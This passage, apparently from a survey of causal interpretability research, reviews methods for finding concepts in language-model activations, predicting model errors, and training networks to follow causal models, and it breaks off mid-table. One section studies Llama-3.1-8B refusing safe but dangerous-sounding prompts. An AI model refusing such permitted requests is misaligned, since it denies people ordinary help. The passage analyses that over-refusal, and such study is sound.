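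Even successful steering would not prove that the method had found the right direction. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that access to a single layer is not enough to identify a unique steering vector, because many vectors have the same effect on behaviour. In its experiments, changing a vector in a direction perpendicular to it preserved 95% to 100% of its effect. The paper restores uniqueness under extra assumptions, including sparsity, statistical independence, testing in several environments and consistency across layers.

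Researchers can check some of the assumptions behind sparse shift autoencoders when designing the data, for example by writing text pairs that change gender and language separately. It is much harder to check that a model represents a concept linearly before anyone has identified the concept, or that the pairs don't also change something the researchers didn't consider.

### Concepts that must change for the answer to change

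Much of what a model represents is irrelevant to any given decision. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) therefore start from a behaviour and look only for the concepts behind it.

The running example is a model that predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose it usually predicts yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers, but for occupations in between, such as accountants, it is more likely to predict yes for men than for women. Grouping the biographies by the probability of a yes gives four classes of behaviour: high earners, medium-earning men, medium-earning women and low earners. The aim is to recover gender and occupation level from the model's activations, given only the class of each biography.

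The logit-linear assumption says that the concepts $c$ determine the probability of each class $k$ through a weighted sum:

$$p(k\mid c)\propto\exp(w_k^{\top}c)$$

A language model's last layer has this form when it scores the next token, and Goyal and colleagues extend the form to whole classes of behaviour. With the assumption alone, a method can recover the concepts only up to an affine transformation.

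The one-sparse assumption separates the concepts. It requires that, for each concept, there is some pair of classes where swapping that concept alone can move an example from one class to the other, and swapping any other single concept can't. That concept is gender for medium-earning women and medium-earning men, and occupation for high and low earners.

Suppose we code gender as 0 or 1 and occupation level as 0, 1 or 2. A female accountant is then $(0,1)$ and a male accountant $(1,1)$, and the difference $(1,0)$ has one non-zero entry. On blended axes it would have two, which the training objective penalises. For classes $k$ and $l$, the method guesses a change $\delta_{kl}$ with a single non-zero entry, and then looks for two examples that differ by that amount:

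$$\min_{i\in k,\ j\in l}\ \|\hat c_j-\hat c_i-\delta_{kl}\|^2$$

It minimises this together with the error in predicting the class, and requires the guessed changes to cover every dimension. If both assumptions hold, then by the theorem the solution recovers the concepts up to order and scaling. The data must also contain suitable examples. If all the lawyers were men and all the accountants women, every lawyer would differ from every accountant in gender as well as occupation.

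In their draft submitted for review, Goyal and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with two or three known concepts, which they mixed in three ways. The table shows the mean correlation with the true concepts. Both baselines lack the one-sparse constraint, and one also learns to predict the class.

| Concepts | Mixing | Full method | Autoencoding | Autoencoding and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
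| 2 | Linear | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Nonlinear, sparse | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 2 | Nonlinear, dense | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 3 | Linear | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 3 | Nonlinear, sparse | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Nonlinear, dense | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The baselines did worse than these numbers might suggest. Even the thoroughly blended axes $u$ and $v$ from the review example would score 0.71 if sentiment and formality were independent with equal variance, so 0.76 is a poor result for two concepts. The small gap in the last row is larger on a stricter measure of whether each learned coordinate captures only one concept, with the full method scoring 0.89 and the better baseline 0.54.

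The next test used real biographies and the activations of three language models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the better baseline. For Qwen-7B it was 0.79 against 0.69, and for the much smaller DistilBERT 0.85 against 0.32. However, the researchers simulated the behaviour by computing the salary judgements from each person's recorded gender and occupation, rather than having a language model make them. The experiment shows that the method can find two concepts in a real model's activations when those concepts determine the labels but, like a probe's accuracy, it does not show that the model itself uses them.

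Goyal and colleagues used the same biographies to compare their method with 64 published sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. The results given here are for the smaller dictionaries, which have about 32,000 features. Together, the features contained nearly all the information about gender and occupation. But the two features that best predicted the class held little more than half of it on average, and their mean score for separating the concepts was 0.08. Even when the researchers used the true labels to pick the best feature for each concept, the highest separation score was 0.76, compared with 0.86 for their own method.

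Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the new method, because the autoencoders were trained without information about the behaviour they were supposed to explain. The autoencoders may also have learned narrower concepts. An autoencoder with separate features for doctors, lawyers and accountants would do badly if it had to represent occupation level with a single feature, even though its features would be sensible. The result is better evidence that sparse autoencoders are awkward for explaining one chosen behaviour than that their features are wrong.

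### What the refusal case study shows

Goyal and colleagues then applied the method to refusing requests, which Llama-3.1-8B does on its own. They collected harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and pseudo-harmful prompts, which sound dangerous but are safe to answer. They grouped the prompts into three classes by the model's probability of refusing and trained the method to find two concepts, without giving it the harmful, harmless and pseudo-harmful labels.

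Training on prediction alone separated the three kinds, but neighbouring groups differed along both learned axes. With the one-sparse constraint, the groups lined up with the axes. Goyal and colleagues interpret one axis as harmfulness and the other as topic. If they are right, over-refusal happens because a safe question about a dangerous-sounding subject resembles a harmful request in topic, and topic alone makes Llama more likely to refuse. That fits the finding, mentioned earlier, that probes for harmful requests often flag benign prompts that sound harmful.

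The picture is weaker evidence than it looks, because the objective rewards differences between classes that lie along a single axis, so the method was partly built to produce a tidy arrangement. Goyal and colleagues also named the axes by looking at where the groups fell. They could not verify the one-sparse assumption, because nobody knows which concepts drive Llama's refusals, though they take the interpretable result as a sign that the assumption suits natural data. A direct test would be to change the supposed topic coordinate and check whether the model answers more of the safe questions while refusing harmful ones as often as before. They leave steering to future work.

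### Links between concepts in a sequence

Neither of these methods uses the order of the text. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, try to recover both the concepts and the links between them. In US legal documents, for instance, "appeals" near the start often leads to "affirmed" later on, when a higher court confirms a decision. Their model of the activation at token $t$ is

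$$a_t=Ac_t,\qquad c_t=\sum_{\tau>0}B_\tau c_{t-\tau}+Mc_t+\varepsilon_t$$

The matrices $B_\tau$ describe how concepts at earlier tokens affect the current ones, and $M$ describes effects within a single token, which may not form loops. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ is independent for each concept. Training minimises

$$\|a_t-\hat a_t\|^2+\alpha\|\hat\varepsilon_t\|_1+\lambda\Big(\sum_\tau\|B_\tau\|_1+\|M\|_1\Big)$$

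The first term measures reconstruction. The second fits the noise to a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a bell curve, so rotating the axes changes the fit. The last term removes unnecessary links.

The method is again guaranteed to recover the concepts up to order and scaling. This guarantee requires, among other things, that the concepts vary enough with their past and that the links are sparse, in the sense that a concept linked to another must also have some link the other doesn't share. A concept for "March" linked only to a concept for full dates would violate this condition. Recovering the causal graph as well requires that no two concepts linked within a token have exactly the same causes at earlier tokens.

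Most of the theory comes from earlier work on nonlinear models, but nobody could run those methods at the size of a language model. They repeatedly compute a Jacobian, a table of how much each variable responds to a small change in each of the others. With several thousand variables, Song and colleagues estimate that one Jacobian takes about ten seconds on a modern graphics processor, and training needs millions of them. Each million would take almost four months, even if the calculation fitted in memory. One earlier method ran out of memory above 200 variables, and another could not handle more than 16. In a linear model, the responses can be calculated directly from $B_\tau$ and $M$, which removes most of this computation.

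On artificial data, the linear version recovered a small set of concepts and both kinds of link almost exactly. With 128 to 1,024 concepts and 50 million samples, the mean correlation between the recovered and true concepts stayed at about 0.9, and computing time grew in proportion to the number of concepts. These data came from the same linear equations that the method assumes.

An intermediate test used real text with obvious patterns. Song and colleagues looked for an expected link, such as "appeals" to "affirmed", and divided its coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The score was 20.0 for legal text, 8.6 for XML and 2.7 for emails. Ordinary sparse autoencoder features with a regression fitted afterwards scored below 1 on all three. The gap for legal text is large enough to take seriously, but the method's own penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero, which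 reduces the standard deviation and raises the score of any link that remains. An equally sparse regression would be a fairer comparison.

Finally, they trained the method on activations from Pythia-160M. As a plain autoencoder, it did about as well as standard designs, reconstructing activations slightly less accurately than a TopK autoencoder and learning features that were about as easy to interpret. The links it found across tokens included one from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them (coefficient 0.81) and one from official words such as "senate" to formal verbs such as "deny" (0.99). Within a token, it linked month names to full dates, though with a coefficient of only 0.02.

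These links are plausible, but they may reflect the documents more than the model. The activations came from existing text, so "affirmed" appears after "appeals" because a court wrote it there, regardless of what Pythia was computing. The link between official words and formal verbs is confounded, like the one between storks and the birth rate, because a document's formal style makes both more common. A shared cause, such as the document's subject, could also explain why Song and colleagues found nationality links spread fairly evenly over 20 tokens. To show that one concept affects another inside the model, a researcher would have to change the first and measure the second.

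The theorem also does not cover the examples. Its proof needs an invertible linear map between concepts and activations, so there can be no more concepts than dimensions. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, but most of the reported links come from a version with 3,072 features. Song and colleagues also trained a version with 768 features.

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) learn a graph of links between sparse autoencoder features on reasoning tasks, then test whether interventions guided by the graph have larger downstream effects than random ones. This is a step towards the missing test, but it is easy to pass, because a graph that identifies influential features could beat random choices even if many of its arrows pointed the wrong way.

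### How much of the evidence has a known answer?

| Method | All variables known | Concepts known, but not how the model uses them | Concepts unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse shift autoencoders | 3 to 10 artificial concepts | Word pairs, phrases, true and false answers | None |
| Causal differentiating concepts | 2 or 3 artificial concepts | Biographies with simulated answers | Llama's refusals |
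| Temporal-instantaneous model | Up to 1,024 artificial concepts | Legal, XML and email text with expected links | Links in Pythia |

The strongest results are in the first column, where the researchers usually generated the data to fit their own assumptions. Methods need to succeed on such data, and the baselines show that success isn't automatic, but it tells us little about whether a language model satisfies the same assumptions. In the middle column, researchers know which concepts they put into the text but not the model's own variables. The last column has no ground truth to check results against, and it is the only one in which the methods could discover something that people did not already expect.

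The most informative tests may be those in which researchers deliberately departed from ideal conditions. Goyal and colleagues' method lost between 0.05 and 0.07 of its score when they replaced linear mixing with dense nonlinear mixing, which suggests that it tolerates some complexity. Sparse shift autoencoders lost far more consistency when the number of concepts was wrong. A good intermediate step would be to run all three methods on networks with known programs, such as the small transformers that Chen and colleagues compared. There, researchers could check whether a method had found the right variables and whether the network used them.

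## Can internal causes predict when a model will be wrong?

A causal explanation can be used to forecast errors, as in the email example. Huang and colleagues similarly took mechanisms that researchers had already found in a real language model on ordinary prompts, altered the prompts so that the model made more mistakes, and used the mechanisms to predict which answers were wrong. This usually worked better than existing methods. However, when Campos, Klassert and Ulges adapted the approach to programming in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), they found a clear advantage on only one of two larger models.

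The simplest existing warning sign is low confidence, when the model assigned a low probability to the tokens of its answer. The main alternative is a correctness probe, a linear classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers. Like any probe, it may rely on differences that the model does not use, and these may not persist when the prompts change.

### Two ways to use a known mechanism

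Huang and colleagues' first method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to estimate whether a model's answer is correct. Suppose researchers know which subspace of a model's activations holds a city's country. A new prompt asks about Cusco, and the model answers Peru. The researchers copy the contents of the subspace from this run into the model's runs on $k$ verified prompts, which are questions about other cities that the model answered correctly. The score is the fraction of these runs in which the model now answers Peru, and a lower score makes the original answer more suspect.

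$$f(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\big[\tau(\mathcal M_{V\leftarrow v(x)}(b_i))=\tau(\mathcal M(x))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal M(x)$ is the model's output on the new prompt, the $b_i$ are the verified prompts, and $V\leftarrow v(x)$ is the insertion. The function $\tau$ again extracts the answer, so Huang and colleagues call this version "output mapping". Another version doesn't need $\tau$ because it scores the probability of the first $n$ tokens of the expected output after the insertion.

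The reasoning behind the method is that an output $Y$ depends partly on the causal variable $V$ and partly on the background $B$, which is everything outside the subspace, such as the wording of the prompt. Trying many verified prompts averages over the background:

$$P(Y\mid V)=\mathbb E_B\big[P(Y\mid V,B)\big]$$

Changing the background should alter an answer that depended on some peculiarity of the new prompt, but not one that came from the known mechanism.

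The formula compares the model's answers with each other, never with the correct answer. If the model retrieves the wrong country for Cusco and stores it in the usual way, all the verified prompts will produce that country and the score will be high. The method can therefore detect when the mechanism breaks down, but not when it works normally on a false belief.

The second method, value probing, uses the same subspace without intervening. Researchers train a linear classifier on the verified prompts to predict the variable's value, such as whether an item costs more than the lower bound in PriceTag. On a new prompt, the score is the probability of the most likely value:

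$$f(x)=\max_j\,p_j(v(x))$$

If the classifier gives the two possible values probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.55, which suggests that the model has not clearly computed either value. But a linear classifier can give a value a probability close to 1 even when the activation is unlike any in its training data, because the probability rises with the activation's distance from the boundary between the two values.

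Neither simulation nor value probing needs examples of wrong answers, which are rare when a model is accurate. Both require locating the variable first, which Huang and colleagues did by running DAS on 10,000 pairs of correctly answered prompts. Simulation also takes more compute than confidence. For an answer of $N$ tokens, confidence takes $N$ forward passes, while simulation with $K$ verified prompts takes $NK$. PriceTag answers ran to 98 tokens, so with 16 verified prompts each prediction would take 1,568 passes. Value probing takes about half as much compute as confidence because it can stop before the model writes its answer.

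### Ten changes to five tasks

Huang and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. Besides PriceTag, the tasks were:

- finding the name that appears only once in a sentence
- giving the country of a city
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books, when asked which book a passage comes from

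Researchers understand the mechanisms for PriceTag and the name task well. For the exam questions, the high-level model has only one intermediate variable, the position of the chosen option, and leaves out how the language model chooses that option.

The researchers changed each task's prompts in two ways that left the underlying problem the same. They built every test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and measured AUC-ROC, for which guessing scores 0.5. The table gives seven of the ten settings. The confidence column shows the best of four versions, and the probe column shows a correctness probe on the prompt's last token.

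| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese instead of American | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries: Japanese template | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Countries: example cities all in Suriname | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
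| Exam: an extra, misleading option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 settings, and it raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. The difference is clearest on PriceTag. The correctness probe scored higher than simulation with output mapping on the original prompts (0.955 versus 0.907), but when the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and simulation fell only to 0.856. Much of what the probe had learned must have correlated with correct answers only in the original format.

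Simulation's advantage over confidence was largest when the change lowered the model's accuracy most. In a finer comparison on the country task, each prompt began with two example cities from one country. With Vietnamese examples, Llama's accuracy fell by only a point, and confidence did as well as simulation (0.933 against 0.932). With examples from Zimbabwe, accuracy fell to 82%, and confidence scored 0.898 against simulation's 0.947. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence scored only 0.739 while simulation stayed at 0.931. This fits Kostin and colleagues' result that causal knowledge helps most after a large shift.

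On the longer Harry Potter passages, simulation scored 0.860, well below the 0.931 for confidence, measured as the probability of the answer's own tokens. But the same confidence score fell to 0.491, no better than guessing, when the researchers reworded the question. Simulation also scored below another method on three of the five tasks with unaltered prompts: PriceTag, the exam questions (0.785 against 0.810 for confidence) and Harry Potter (0.919 against 0.940 for the probe). It is a poor choice for someone who expects the prompts to stay the same, particularly given the extra work it requires.

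Value probing was much less dependable. It scored 0.777 on the new currency format, better than every method except simulation, but only 0.611 on the Chinese names. Its score on the examples from Suriname was 0.652, well below the ordinary probe.

### How much of the gain comes from the cause?

Some of the gain comes from using the causal analysis to choose where to train a probe. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary correctness probes on activations at the location of the causal variable. These scored 0.806 with Chinese names, compared with 0.607 for probes at the last token. They scored 0.917 against 0.858 with the examples from Suriname, and 0.693 against 0.627 with the new currency format. On the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable was at the last token, so the two probes scored about the same.

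Simulation added more, but sometimes only with a good way of extracting the answer. When the researchers scored the first tokens instead of using an output mapping, the result was 0.624 on the new currency format, no better than an ordinary probe, and 0.655 on the reworded Harry Potter question, below the 0.739 for confidence. A model can express Yes in many ways in a long answer, and output mapping ignores the differences. Somebody has to write that mapping for each task, which is easy for Yes and No but hard for an essay.

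The near-perfect scores on the name task also call for some caution. The causal variable in this task is the position of the name that appears once, and Huang and colleagues let a researcher get the expected position from either the test sentence or the model's answer. A program that can find the position in the sentence can also work out the right answer directly, so the scores would mean less if the expected position came from the sentence.

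The main limitation is that researchers must already know at least part of the mechanism. Huang and colleagues argue that partial knowledge is enough, and the exam results partly support this, since simulation scored 0.810 with the misleading option even though the high-level model leaves out the subject matter. However, that score was only 0.04 higher than confidence, compared with a lead of more than 0.2 on the two tasks with well-understood mechanisms.

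The choice of test conditions also favours the method. The researchers picked changes that made the model noticeably less accurate, and discarded unclear outputs (fewer than 10% of the total). This is a reasonable way to study errors, but the Vietnamese examples suggest that simulation's lead would be smaller on a random sample of changes.

Balanced test sets can also make a warning sign look more practical than it is. Suppose a warning sign flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. On a balanced test set, where half the answers are wrong, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. On the longer Harry Potter passages, Llama was right 96% of the time, so only about 14% of the flagged answers would be wrong. That might be good enough for choosing which answers to check by hand, but not for blocking them automatically.

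Huang and colleagues did little testing on larger models. With Llama-2-13b-chat, on the unaltered country task, simulation scored 0.877 and the best confidence measure scored 0.649. They did not run simulation on the 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computation.

### The same methods on code

Campos and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged, with a single Yes or No, whether each of its programs was correct. The models were mediocre judges. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct and incorrect programs) was between 57% and 74%. The researchers then tried to predict which verdicts were right.

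They assumed only one causal variable, the model's internal verdict, and used DAS to find a six-dimensional subspace for it. To simulate, they inserted the contents of this subspace into 16 cases that the model had judged correctly. They fitted each method on programs in Python, C++ or Java, then tested it on the same language and the other two. No problem appeared in both training and testing.

| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
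|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

On Qwen, all three trained methods did equally well in the original language, but the causal ones' performance dropped much less when the language changed. Value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a 95% margin of error of 0.021. On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

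The methods transferred less well to a different benchmark. When trained on competition problems and tested on practical tasks that call software libraries, every trained method for Qwen scored between 0.453 and 0.485, worse than guessing. In the other direction, the causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695, much better than the correctness probe (0.516) but close to plain confidence (0.669). The causal methods also had no advantage at predicting whether the program itself was correct. This makes sense because the subspace is supposed to represent the model's judgment of the program, which was often wrong.

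Campos and colleagues tested whether the gain on Qwen came from the causal subspace or just from using six dimensions instead of thousands. Random six-dimensional subspaces scored 0.48 to 0.61 in new languages, while the learned one scored 0.70 to 0.75, so the choice of subspace mattered. The intervention didn't help, though, since simulation was no better than value probing. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, simulation was usually much better. The tasks may explain the difference, because little separates the causal variable from the answer when the answer is a one-token verdict.

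The gpt-oss result raises a more basic problem, which is that a subspace can control a model's verdicts without helping to predict its errors. In the later layers, swapping the subspace between programs almost always swapped the verdict, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.91 to 0.95. Yet value probes in those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages, no better than random subspaces. In earlier layers, where swaps worked only 54% to 64% of the time, the probes scored 0.56 to 0.68. Huang and colleagues had found that subspaces with higher interchange accuracy generally predicted errors better, with some exceptions in early layers. They attribute these exceptions to variables that a model may compute easily whether or not its final answer is right. A variable that fully controls a model's verdicts controls both the right and the wrong ones, so finding it does not necessarily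 help to distinguish them.

Even on Qwen, the methods mostly identified programming problems whose solutions the model judged unreliably. When Campos and colleagues compared verdicts on different solutions to the same problem, the ordinary probe and both causal methods scored about 0.62. A developer could use the predictions to decide which problems need proper testing, but they would be little help in choosing between two candidate programs.

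### Does a readable feature make a better probe?

Sparse autoencoders might avoid the need for a known mechanism. If their features match concepts, a probe built on a few relevant features should ignore shortcuts and keep working when the prompts change. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* as part of a comparison on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they selected the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. Their baseline was a logistic regression on the raw activations.

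Eight of the datasets had shifted versions, including translated prompts, names with altered spelling or syntax, and harder examples of grammar and logic tasks. On Gemma-2-9B, the baseline generalised better overall. The autoencoder probes also gave no consistent advantage when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

One autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC-ROC of 0.99. On French translations it scored 0.64, because it was not active at all on the French phrase. Its automatically written description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English examples, but a researcher could not have predicted the French failure from it.

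Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts caused the drop in scores under shift, by asking a language model to rank features by relevance and removing the less relevant ones. This raised the scores on two shifted tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered them. The larger problem was that even the relevant features did not generalize to the shifted data. These experiments are evidence against readable features as a source of robustness. They are weaker evidence about causal features, because the researchers selected features by their association with the labels and did not test whether Gemma used them.

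Such changes are routine once a model is in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which popular chatbots handle every day.

### Measuring how easily an answer changes

Another approach is to intervene without first working out the mechanism. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, push a model's activations until its answer changes, and treat answers that change easily as doubtful. They first use a tool called the Jacobian lens to estimate, at each of the last ten layers, which word the model is closest to producing. They take the most common of these words and build a steering vector for it. Then they add or subtract the vector at increasing strength $\alpha$ until the meaning of the answer changes:

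$$\alpha^*(x)=\min|\alpha|\quad\text{such that the steered answer differs in meaning from the original}$$

On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, the average margin $\alpha^*$ for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.151 for correct answers and 0.047 for incorrect ones. Across three models and five datasets, the margin predicted errors modestly well, with an AUC-ROC between 0.56 and 0.75. An answer that is hard to change can require up to 100 steered runs, since the search covers 50 strengths in each direction. However, the method needs no high-level model and no labels for right and wrong answers.

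It did poorly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, with scores below 0.58 for all three models. The models' wrong answers to these questions had unusually large margins. A strongly learned misconception resists steering much as a fact does, and counterfactual simulation should have the same weakness. Probes trained on labelled answers may detect such errors better. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which covers 11 models, reports that internal probes beat output-based measures on TruthfulQA but only tied with them on standard questions.

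### Predicting failures before anyone writes the questions

All these methods require running the model on the input in question. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict which combinations of concepts will cause errors before anyone has written a question that combines them. The Kempner Institute published a short account of the work, also titled *Adversarial Concept Search*, in November 2026.

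The idea starts from superposition, which forces some features to have overlapping directions. In theory, later layers can still separate them perfectly as long as few are active at once and there is no noise. Lu and colleagues suppose that real models separate them imperfectly, and do worst when the directions of two concepts in the same question are close together. For a set $S$ of relevant directions $a_i$, they define compositional interference as

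$$\text{CI}=\max_{i\in S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S,\,j\neq i}|\cos(a_i,a_j)|$$

For two directions, the interference is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they are perpendicular and 0.25 when they are 60 degrees apart.

For the question "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", Lu and colleagues run the model separately on two simpler questions, who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, and record an activation for each. They subtract the average activation for similar prompts from each one, compute the interference between the two results, and rank all possible two-step questions from highest to lowest interference. They include only questions for which the model answers both parts correctly, so any error must come from combining them.

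They score the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is higher when the failures are nearer the top. A random ordering gets a score equal to the overall failure rate.

| Model | Failure rate on two-step questions | PR-AUC of the interference ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |

The ranking is clearly better than chance on all three models, but it is a weak guide to any single question, since the correlation between interference and a correct answer on Llama was only −0.21. The ranking also depends heavily on subtracting the averages. Without that step, Llama's PR-AUC was 0.778, slightly worse than a random ordering, and the correlation changed sign. Raw activations mostly reflect the type of prompt, and different types have different failure rates, so differences between types hide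 the relationship within each type.

A developer using this method would still have to write and run some combined questions first, because Lu and colleagues chose the layer by checking predictions on a tenth of the examples. But the method could save a lot of work when there are many thousands of combinations.

Experiments on small transformers trained to follow artificial commands, such as "jump twice", helped to rule out simpler explanations. In 11 of 13 settings, errors were more closely related to interference than to how often the concepts appeared, or appeared together, in the training data. Lu and colleagues also trained 75 models on identical data from different random starting points. For each model, they ranked all 75 sets of interference scores from worst to best at predicting that model's errors. The model's own scores ranked 42nd on average, compared with 38th expected by chance.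 The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of what the scores capture seems to be common to all the models.

The evidence is also correlational. Lu and colleagues measured the angles but did not change them, so another property of the concepts could be causing both the overlap and the errors. A more direct test would be to move two concepts apart inside a model and check whether the model then combines them correctly.

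In a second application, they treated answering a question in a foreign language as combining a fact with a language. They compared the activation for the English version of each question with the main directions of variation in text from the other language. On Llama-3.2-3B, the resulting ranking scored above the failure rate in all ten languages. The margin was largest in Dutch (0.419 against 0.219) and smallest in Korean (0.769 against 0.710). On two other models, the ranking scored above the failure rate in 19 of 20 cases.

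The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B, where the PR-AUC was 0.226, slightly below the failure rate of 0.237. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may store some facts directly in Chinese instead of going through English. If so, the prediction failed because Qwen was not combining the two things whose angle they had measured.

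## Can causal knowledge change what a model learns from its training data?

Several groups have used causal findings to change what a model learns. This has worked in small or narrow tests, sometimes very well, but simple remedies such as editing the data or stopping training early have often worked nearly as well. In one of the most careful experiments, the unwanted behaviour came back when training continued for longer.

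### Training a network to follow a causal model

The oldest of these methods uses interchange interventions for training instead of testing. In distributed alignment search, researchers freeze the network's weights and search for the subspace that plays a variable's role. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, did the reverse. They chose the location in advance and trained the weights until swaps at that location had the effect the causal model predicted. If $V$ is a variable in the causal model $\mathcal C$, and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network $\mathcal N_\theta$ assigned to it, interchange intervention training minimises

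$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(\text{II}(\mathcal C,b,s,V),\ \text{II}(\mathcal N_\theta,b,s,\Pi(V))\big)$$

where $\text{II}$ is the output on the base input $b$ after a swap from the source input $s$. If the loss reaches zero, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

Their smallest example is a network that computes "and" for two inputs, where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two hidden values, $h_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2$ and $h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2$, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1, which is correct for all four inputs. In the causal model, $h_1$ should stand for the first input and $h_2$ for the second. Suppose we run the network on the base input $(0,1)$, where $h_2=0.5$, and replace $h_1$ with its value of 0.45 from the source input $(1,0)$. The causal model now outputs "true" because both variables are true, but the network outputs "false" because the sum is 0.95. Ordinary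 testing cannot reveal this mismatch, because no input produces that pair of hidden values. A single training step on such a swap raised interchange intervention accuracy from 81% to 100% and left the network's ordinary outputs unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues then tried larger tasks. In one, an image network receives four handwritten digits in a grid, and the first digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training data leave out certain digits in each position, and the test uses the missing combinations. In another task, a network must carry out commands in a grid world, such as walking to a small red circle. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on unfamiliar inputs. "Multi-task" means training the network so that a linear classifier can also read each variable's value from the assigned activations.

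| Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary training | Multi-task | Interchange training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in new positions | 0 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Commands: new colour combinations | 56 | 77 | 74 | 80 |
| Commands: new size combinations | 42 | 39 | 66 | 75 |
| Commands: new directions | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Commands: longer routes | 6 | 9 | 10 | 26 |

The jump from 0 to 94% depended on also swapping activations between positions, for example from the bottom-left digit to the top-right one. Without those swaps, accuracy on the test was 0.09%. Swaps between positions expose the later layers to the combinations that the training data leave out, so they work partly as extra data. When the researchers instead cut up the images, swapped the pieces and labelled the results with the causal model, accuracy was 91%.

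On a third task, BERT judged whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. An earlier BERT model had reached about 90% accuracy. Both interchange training and extra data brought accuracy close to 100%, but after training on extra data, swaps inside the network mostly failed to have the effects the causal model predicted. The two methods therefore produced about equally robust models on this task, but interchange training made the network easier to predict and control.

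The method is still used, but mainly as a specialist tool. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, supports it and includes an example with GPT-2. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, drawing on physiologists' causal models. No such models exist for most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

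### Removing a shortcut by inspection

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ask much less of the researcher, who only has to recognise an irrelevant feature on seeing it. They call their method SHIFT, and tested it on a classifier that infers a person's profession from a short biography. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and nothing in the data favoured profession over gender. The procedure was as follows:

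1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each sparse autoencoder feature were zero, and keep the influential features. There were 67.
3. Read the passages on which each feature is most active, and judge whether it has anything to do with the profession. The researchers rejected 55 of the 67, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
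4. Set the rejected features to zero. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
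|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Sees only similarity to a list of concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
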